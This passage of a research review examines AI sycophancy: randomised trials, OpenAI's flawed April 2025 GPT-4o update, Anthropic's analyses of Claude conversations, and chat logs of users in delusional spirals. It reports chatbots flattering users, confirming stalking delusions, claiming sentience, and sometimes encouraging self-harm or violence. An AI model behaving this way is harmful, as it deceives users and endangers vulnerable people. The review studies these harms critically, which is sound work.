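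Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a possible early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They classified 23% of participants this way and estimated that one extra person would fit this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one. This classification is based on trends in a few ratings and is not a diagnosis. The behavioural evidence is more mixed. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did, but the rate did not differ significantly between the two versions overall.

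After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which covered loneliness and social connection (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues think this may be a missed benefit rather than a harm, because the emotional group's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session.

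Sycophancy also changed, although the researchers did not set out to vary it. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% with the vector at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of vector settings. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the model's agreement with users, and some from its jokes and personal questions. The trial cannot separate the two, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone.

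The two trials also had different results on how understood participants felt over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, this feeling grew over three weeks in the sycophantic and neutral conditions, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial it declined over four weeks in all conditions, and faster with the friendlier versions. Affirmation may keep its appeal longer than simulated friendship, but this is only a guess, because the trials used different models, topics and questions.

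### Whether it matters that the assistant remembers

Many commercial assistants now remember past conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effects they found. Kirk and colleagues tested memory by giving half their participants an assistant with summaries of earlier sessions. Participants noticed the memory, but it had no significant effect on how much they liked the assistant or on their psychological health. It led them to see the assistant as slightly more like a friend than a tool, though, by 3 points out of 100.

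Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, reached a similar result in a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people talked about relationships with an assistant that had access to their earlier conversations, their answers to a long personal survey, or no information about them. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the assistant, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did.

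The researchers did not vary sycophancy in this trial. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can make models more sycophantic. Neither trial tested a deliberately sycophantic assistant with a memory.

### Following the advice

Researchers can also use long trials to test whether people act on an assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes, then questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies.

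At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to appear cooperative, but the results suggest that people often act on a chatbot's advice about personal matters.

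Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups were about equal. People who followed the advice about their problem reported greater improvements, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about a hobby. Perhaps those who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The control group also talked to an AI, so the study cannot show how either kind of conversation compares with none.

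Luettgau and colleagues did not vary sycophancy, but they had a language model score the conversations for it. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. In a later, unplanned analysis of the score's parts, people were more likely to report following the advice if their chatbot had flattered them more or had sought more validation from them. People who invite flattery may also differ from others in ways that affect whether they take advice.

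Two findings together give a more direct reason to expect that people will act on sycophantic advice. In the three-week trial, participants with the sycophantic assistant intended more strongly to do what it suggested, and in Luettgau and colleagues' study, such intentions strongly predicted what people later reported doing. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. A person who has neglected a friend might therefore get worse advice from this assistant and be more willing to follow it.

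### People who choose to use a chatbot more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant differences between the conditions in loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. The researchers did not vary sycophancy, and the engaging voice is the closest they came to varying warmth. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

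People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers had not assigned anyone to heavier use, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment. Heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might use a chatbot more.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar association over a longer period. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more socially involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But after adjusting for earlier well-being and current use, the researchers found that involvement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later.

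Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. They measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so their data fit the reverse explanation about as well. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may turn to a chatbot. The survey did not measure sycophancy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' randomised trial, people given the sycophantic assistant spent about as much time with others as people given the neutral one. The trial's three weeks may be too short for anyone's social life to shrink, and people who agree to 12 paid sessions may use an assistant differently from those who seek one out for company.

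## What deployed chatbots and their users show

Researchers cannot ethically try to make volunteers delusional, and the longest experiments on chatbot use have lasted about a month. Evidence on severe harm and longer use therefore comes from OpenAI's account of a failed update, logs of real conversations, reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, and discussions on Reddit.

Tests may also misjudge how much sycophancy people encounter in real use, because researchers often reach models through an API, a programming connection, rather than through an ordinary app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models reached in these two ways.

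### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

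OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

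OpenAI's usual checks before release had mostly looked good. The company ran the model on sets of test questions, then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests measure ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

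In an earlier post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, it gave more detail about the overruled testers and the missing test, and committed to blocking future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's A/B test compared a more sycophantic model with the one its customers already had, a comparison that most experiments on approval lack. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared a sycophantic assistant with one that condemned users. But OpenAI published no figures from the test, and the update changed several things at once, so users may have liked something other than the extra agreement.

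It is also unclear why the test users liked a model that others soon complained about. Users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them, much as ratings of the relationship-seeking assistants in Kirk and colleagues' trial fell over a month. Alternatively, most users may have liked the update throughout while a minority had alarming conversations, which an average rating would hide. OpenAI did not report that ratings fell before it withdrew the update, so the episode does not show that users in general turned against it.

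### Requests for personal guidance

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, measured how often Claude is sycophantic when people ask it what to do in their lives. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In 37,657 of these, people asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a partner.

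Another Claude model graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

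Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Part of this difference comes from the grading, which counts giving in under pressure as sycophancy, and that can happen only when a user pushes back. Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where 21% of users pushed back, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But if pushback raises the sycophancy rate by nine percentage points, the six-point difference in pushback would add only about half a point. Most of the gap between relationships and other topics must have another cause, perhaps that Claude cannot check what an absent partner did.

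The 9% may be too low, because a grading model with tendencies like Claude's could misclassify sycophancy as kindness. Anthropic staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand. The figure is not comparable with the endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues reported, because a reply can endorse a user's action without being sycophantic if the action was right.

Anthropic used these results to train Claude Opus 4.7. In a deliberately difficult test, the model was sycophantic on relationship questions about half as often as its predecessor. The study includes no user ratings, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

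### Conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards, they mainly rated the potential for each outcome, from none to severe. For false beliefs, the potential might be mild if Claude left a wrong statistic uncorrected, and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

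One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

Sycophantic validation was the most common way that conversations could distort someone's beliefs, and the chatbot rarely invented things outright. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly told users they were right to think they were being stalked or watched, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The other two problems overlap less with sycophancy. For example, someone who has Claude write every message to a romantic interest may be giving up a decision even if Claude never flattered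 them.

These rates are approximate. In validation tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that is one level off could count a moderate case as severe. They are also rates per conversation rather than per user, so 76 severe conversations in 100,000 could come from 76 people or from one.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not fit their values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because most people would not return to the same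 conversation to report what happened. However, some of the users who appeared to have adopted a false belief may have held it before the conversation.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. The researchers identified many of those cases by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

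Users may give a thumbs-up to a reply because they are satisfied with a belief they have not yet found to be false. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. The ratings also don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply to the same question.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Picking replies this way did not much change the share that were disempowering, whereas raw user ratings favoured such replies.

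### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the most severe cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, using the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

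The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model then labelled every message. On a test sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers checked all 133 messages that the model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, and rejected the label for 51 of them. Many of the labels they did not check individually may also be wrong.

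Users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that their idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

Moore and colleagues put the overall share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that only summarise what the user said, which a good therapist also does to show understanding, so the 37.5% figure is better evidence of sycophancy. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who did not become delusional, so it is unclear from the logs which of these behaviours distinguish a harmful conversation from one that is just long.

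The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in a third of cases. (Moore and colleagues also give this figure as 17%, which looks like a confusion with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

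The participants did not rate their conversations, but in the logs all 19 expressed affection for the chatbot or a sense of friendship with it. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as others. A company that measured warmth or time spent would have counted these conversations as successes, but the users or their relatives later submitted them as records of harm.

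### Why a count of cases gives no rate

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people submitted to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people and most of the rest from relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breaking down, and four described a death by suicide.

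Besides the 50 cases, the chatbot may have validated the person's beliefs in some of the other 52, because not everyone was asked whether it had. Relatives were asked whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive, which may be one reason that belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme. The clinicians agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions.

Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Journalists have described further cases, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists some of them with each person's earlier difficulties. One man had no psychiatric history but had barely slept and had sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. These counts can't simply be added together, because the same person may appear in a support group's files, a newspaper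 and a study of chat logs.

The Human Line Project's 185 reports would represent 1,850 affected people if one in ten had filled in its form, and 185,000 if one in a thousand had. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably rises when the press covers the subject. Even a complete count of cases would not give a prevalence without the number of users. Morrin and colleagues state that their data provide neither a prevalence nor evidence of causation.

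OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). This figure does not show how often ChatGPT causes such symptoms, because some people in any group of that size will be psychotic or manic in a given week. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have had symptoms without it.

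What counts as a case is also disputed. Most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany them in psychosis, and *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues against treating "AI psychosis" as a new disorder. A count limited to diagnosed psychosis would be much smaller than one that included every strange belief a chatbot had encouraged.

Despite these problems, the cases show that people have lost jobs, marriages and in some cases their lives during episodes in which a chatbot agreed with their delusions. Experiments have mostly found small average effects of sycophancy, but with only a few hundred volunteers, they are unlikely to detect rare disasters. If one user in 10,000 were severely harmed, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

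### Users' reactions on Reddit

Most users who notice sycophancy have less dramatic experiences. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. The researchers searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, then read a selection closely to identify themes.

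Many users found the praise meaningless. One complained that every technical answer began by admiring the question. Others no longer trusted ChatGPT's opinion of their work, since it approved of everything, including business ideas that one user had deliberately made bad. Another user, who had been convinced that their project would succeed, found it painful to realise that this confidence came from flattery, and gave up the project.

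Other users valued the same behaviour. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation described ChatGPT's validation as a comfort, and some credited it with saving their lives. Several said that it had helped them recognise that someone was abusing them. Not all of this was sycophancy, since it is accurate to tell an abused person that they are not to blame. But some users also defended validation that came without any challenge, and one argued that a person going through a divorce had needed it.

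Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour and 10% expressed positive ones. Opinion may not have been evenly divided, however, because these figures come from counting emotional words, which can misclassify sarcasm as enthusiasm. The forum also attracts people with strong views about ChatGPT, and users who had not noticed the flattery would have had no reason to post about it.

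The accounts fit the idea that people judge a chatbot by whether it gives them the advice or comfort they came for. The same person can want advice one day and comfort another. Some of the users who felt comforted may also have been at risk of dependence, which others on the forum compared to addiction.

### Who influenced whom

A chat log may not show whether the chatbot strengthened a user's belief. Suppose someone suspects that their colleagues are plotting against them. They ask a chatbot about it every night for a month, it agrees each time, and by the end they are certain. The chatbot may have turned a passing worry into a conviction, or the person may have been becoming paranoid anyway and kept returning because it agreed.

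Sharma et al. found that users usually took an active part in conversations that could distort their beliefs. Most sought validation and built on what the chatbot confirmed, and they rarely tested whether a belief was true. The mathematical models of delusional spirals assume the same behaviour. The finding fits both versions of the story about the colleagues, but it rules out a simple account in which chatbots plant delusions in passive users.

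The order of messages offers some further evidence. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, a user's delusional message had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's messages had a weaker but longer-lasting influence on the user. However, a third factor could produce the same pattern. For instance, the messages of someone entering a manic episode may become more delusional hour by hour, and the chatbot's replies may predict this only because they reflect the person's worsening state.

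In most of the 86 dated reports to the Human Line Project, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI released its sycophantic update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. But the update lasted only a few days, so it cannot by itself explain a six-month cluster. ChatGPT was also gaining users during this period. The website form that collected the reports opened in August, and people were probably most likely to report recent harm.

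The April update could allow a better test, because users did not choose when their chatbot became more sycophantic. OpenAI could compare what the same people wrote before, during and after those few days. If they became surer of their grievances or more grandiose when the model changed, and less so after it changed back, their prior views could not easily explain the shift. OpenAI's two post-mortems include no such comparison. Anthropic proposes to interview Claude users after they have received guidance. Those interviews could show what people did next, but not what they would have done without the guidance.

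## Who is most affected

A chatbot might harm some people more than others because they seek its agreement more often, or because the same amount of agreement may change their minds more. For example, a lonely person who asks a chatbot about every quarrel would hear far more agreement than someone with many friends who asks about one in ten, even if a single reply affects both of them equally.

Most research on vulnerable users is about who seeks out chatbots. To find out who is more easily influenced by them, researchers have to give different kinds of people the same assistant and compare the effects.

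### Who seeks agreement

Lonely and anxious people tend to find chatbots more appealing than other people do. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 people aged 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. Those with more attachment anxiety, a worry that other people will reject or abandon them, were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. Lonelier people were also more likely to find them easier, but only in the younger group, and the evidence for that age difference was marginal.

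In *I am here for you* (2025), young adolescents and their parents compared two chatbots that offered support for an everyday problem with peers. One talked like a friend and the other was open about being a machine. Adolescents preferred the friendly style more than their parents did, and socially or emotionally vulnerable adolescents were especially likely to prefer it, although adolescents judged both styles about equally helpful. This is only indirect evidence that vulnerable adolescents seek sycophancy, because a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user.

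Some people may seek agreement from a chatbot because they can't get support elsewhere. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) quotes a transgender participant who would ask a chatbot for affirmation because looking for it elsewhere could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic". Others in the study disliked how agreeable chatbots were, and one compared them to a "yes man".

Narcissism and poor mental health are also associated with heavier or more problematic use of AI. PsyPost's *Narcissistic individuals are more prone to problematic use of generative AI* describes a correlation between narcissism and such use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Neither result shows that sycophantic replies affect narcissistic or depressed people more than others.

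### Why differences between people are hard to detect

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that makes an effect larger or smaller. Suppose sycophancy raises lonely people's confidence that they were right by 0.25 standard deviations, and everyone else's by 0.15. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is 0.20. The interaction, the difference between the two groups' effects, is 0.10.

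The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) why a study that can detect an average effect will probably miss an interaction, which is a difference in that effect between groups. For example, a study might have N participants, half of them lonely, with half of each group using a sycophantic assistant and half a neutral one. Their answers have a standard deviation of 1.

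The average effect is a difference between two groups of N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2)), or 2/√N. The interaction compares four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is √(4 × 1/(N/4)), or 4/√N, which is twice as large.

A study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting an average effect of 0.20 therefore takes 784 people, and detecting an interaction of 0.10 takes 12,544, or 16 times as many. The interaction is half as large, and its standard error is twice as large at the same sample size. The standard error must therefore shrink to a quarter of that size, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

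The number falls quickly if the groups differ more:

| Effect on lonely people | Effect on others | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 12,544 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3,136 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 784 |

A study of 784 people would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction in the first row. A statistically significant estimate from such a study would, on average, be more than three times the true size. Significant moderators from small studies are therefore suspect too.

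These figures assume equal groups, but vulnerable people are usually a minority. The smallest group contributes most to the error (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). If 10% of participants were lonely, detecting an interaction of 0.10 would take about 35,000 people.

### Attitudes to AI and experience with it

In their experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Judging by the corrected p-values for studies 2a and 3, they ran roughly 260 tests of whether one of these characteristics changed the effect of sycophancy. Twelve tests fell below the usual 5% threshold, and about 13 would be expected to do so by chance if none of the characteristics made a difference.

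Only one of the 12 interactions remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In study 2a, where people imagined a conflict, sycophancy raised perceived rightness by an extra 0.3 points for each additional point on a scale of favourable attitudes to AI. In study 3, where people discussed a real conflict, the same interaction was not significant (p = 0.08 before correction and 0.83 after).

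The results for repair intention are more consistent. For each extra point on the scale of attitudes to AI, sycophancy reduced repair intention by a further 0.21 points in study 2a and 0.20 in study 3. Neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but two such similar estimates from separate samples are stronger evidence than either alone. If the relationship is real, someone 2.5 points more favourable to AI than average would show about twice the average effect in study 3. However, these two results were picked from a long list, so their similarity could be due to chance.

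Participants also completed the attitude scale after the assistant had replied. A convincing defence of their behaviour might have led them to rate AI more favourably. The same problem affects perceived objectivity, which strengthened the effects of sycophancy on perceived rightness and repair intention in study 2b. People could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, and some may have called it objective because it had persuaded them.

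In study 3, people with more positive attitudes to AI were more willing to use the assistant again, by 0.43 points for each extra point on the attitude scale. But sycophancy did not raise that willingness significantly more among them than among others.

Experience with AI does not seem to make people easier to mislead. In the paid decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the default chatbot had a stronger moderating effect on regular AI users than on others (p = 0.02). Regular users may ask better questions or give more weight to the answers. Giving answers more weight would help when a chatbot provides useful information, as it did in those tasks, but could do harm when it only agrees with the user.

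Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a downside of AI showed no detectable difference from others in how they responded to the default chatbot (p = 0.89 and 0.91). Cheng and colleagues measured AI knowledge by how many models participants had heard of, and it did not significantly change any effect after correction. But recognising the names of models is a poor test of AI literacy, and none of these measures shows whether someone can spot a one-sided answer.

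### Personality and social ties

Cheng and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a sycophantic assistant sways agreeable people more easily than others, even though agreeable people tend to be trusting and avoid conflict. In study 3, sycophancy raised agreeable people's willingness to return to the assistant less than it raised other people's, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The personality questionnaire had only ten questions to cover five traits, and imprecise measurement makes any real interaction between agreeableness and sycophancy look smaller.

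In a study of 800 people, sycophancy raised willingness to return by an average of 0.61 points (standard error 0.14). The estimated effect was 0.58 points smaller among men (standard error 0.27), which would put it at about 0.3 points for men and 0.9 for everyone else. The difference was not significant after correction, and the sample was too small to estimate it precisely. The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to one larger than the average effect.

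In Ibrahim and colleagues' preregistered moderator tests for the three-week trial, effects on the four main outcomes did not vary significantly with the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. In the single-conversation study of how much effort people expected it would take to be understood, their closeness to the friend, relative or partner they had named made no significant difference.

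That study gives little reason to think that the type of relationship matters. Effects were slightly larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner, with an effect on expected effort of d = 0.21 for friends and relatives and 0.18 overall.

The three-week trial had about 680 people in its sycophantic and neutral conditions combined, and its significant effects were around d = 0.2. If the effect were 0.25 for people with weak social ties and 0.15 for people with strong ties, the trial would have had about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect were 0.4 for people with weak ties and zero for people with strong ties, the chance would have been about 75%. The trial is therefore some evidence against the idea that sycophancy harms only isolated people, but almost no evidence that it affects isolated and well-connected people equally.

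No experiment on sycophantic AI seems to have measured users' self-esteem, narcissism or need for validation before the chat and tested whether these traits changed the effect. The gap matters because self-enhancement theory and self-verification theory make different predictions about people with low self-regard. Loneliness has received almost as little attention. Social network size is only a rough substitute for measuring it, since people with many friends can be lonely.

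### Expertise

*Invisible Saboteurs* suggests that sycophancy harms learners most, who hold more misconceptions and benefit more from correction. But all 24 of its participants were novices, so it cannot show that experts are safer. No experiment appears to have given experts and novices the same sycophantic assistant.

Experts probably make fewer mistakes for an assistant to agree with. But when an expert is wrong, agreement may mislead them just as much, as it did the pathologists whose mistaken estimates an AI reinforced. Experts may also have less reason to check an answer that matches their own.

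Telling a chatbot how much you know about a subject seems to have little effect on how often it agrees with you. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) gave language models questions along with a user's incorrect opinion, and the models agreed with the mistake 63.7% of the time on average. Users claimed to be beginners, intermediate or advanced, but this changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model. If experts are better protected, it must therefore be because of their own knowledge and not because they get more careful replies.

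### Adolescents and people with mental illness

The sycophancy experiments seem to have tested only adults. However, in one survey of 3,466 American adolescents, cited in the review of adolescent mental health, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. These self-reports don't show how strongly the replies affected the adolescents.

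No experiment seems to have varied sycophancy among people with a psychiatric illness. According to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the most direct evidence on AI and psychosis comes from case reports and conceptual papers. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes it as equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which makes their condition worse.

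### "Almost anyone" or mainly the vulnerable?

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that "almost anyone can be susceptible" to sycophantic AI, not only people who were already vulnerable. An earlier version of the paper said "anyone". The size of the average effect is better evidence for either wording than the lack of significant moderators, which is weak support.

In study 3, perceived rightness differed by 1.04 points between the sycophantic and challenging conditions. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 can differ by at most six points, so at least 17% of people (1.04 / 6) must have responded differently to the two assistants. If those people typically moved by two points, the share would be about half. The effect therefore cannot be confined to a tiny vulnerable minority, although it includes the influence of the challenging assistant, which told people they were wrong.

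The same reasoning is much less informative about the three-week trial. The 0.19-point gap in satisfaction with social interactions could come from a six-point drop among just 3% of people, a two-point drop among roughly 10%, or a small drop among nearly everyone.

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend assuming, as a rough default, that a direct intervention has no effect on half of people and that its average effect on the rest is half of its effect when it works as intended. An average effect of 0.2 would then correspond to an effect of 0.8 on someone for whom it worked fully. The rule is meant for planning studies, but it illustrates how a small average can hide much larger effects on some people.

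Severe harm to a very small group would barely change the average. If sycophancy lowered the well-being of 1% of users by two standard deviations and did not affect the rest, average well-being would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial with about 340 people in each condition has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so it could not distinguish this drop from no effect.

Such a trial might not include anyone from the group at greatest risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, though *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cautions that this figure comes from an automated analysis. At that rate, a sycophantic condition with 340 people would have only about a one in five chance of including anyone with these signs. The true chance is probably lower, because someone in a manic or psychotic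 state may be less likely to sign up for a paid study, pass its attention checks and finish it.

Researchers also design their experiments to avoid severe harm. Cheng and colleagues chose minor conflicts for study 3 and told the assistant to offer to skip sensitive topics. The three-week trial capped each conversation at 20 turns, while the chat logs from delusional spirals were far longer.

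## Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

In experiments, many people do not notice when an AI assistant is flattering them. People who are warned about the flattery trust the assistant less, but do not clearly change their minds about the subject they discussed with it.

### Who notices

The 24 students in *Invisible Saboteurs* each used a sycophantic and a corrective chatbot. Interviewers then asked whether they had noticed any differences, without hinting that there were any. Seven students described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or suggesting fewer alternatives. Five noticed only other things, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed nothing. The 71% reported in the paper's introduction as detecting no differences includes the five who noticed other things. With so few students, the share of similar people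 who would notice something related to sycophancy could be from about 15% to 49%.

The students noticed some of the consequences. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much it had improved their work, but not significantly higher for helpfulness or reliability. Some blamed themselves for the difference, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because their own questions had not been open-ended.

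Knowing that chatbots flatter people did not ensure that students noticed it. When interviewers asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 of the 24 students described one contradicting itself to agree with them, but only four of those 12 had recognised the sycophancy in the experiment. One student explained that someone absorbed in a problem keeps "following down the same path" without noticing.

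People may not need to notice sycophancy to be protected from it. Students who often used language models were no more likely than others to detect the sycophancy, but it did significantly less damage to the accuracy of their beliefs. Habits such as asking for alternatives may have protected them. This result is tentative because it comes from only 24 people.

People are better at noticing sycophancy when they know what to look for. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a scripted AI reply at one of five levels, from critical to effusive. They rated each reply on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". Their ratings of sycophancy rose with each level, as intended, and rose especially sharply between polite support and openly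 taking the user's side. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the replies became flattering.

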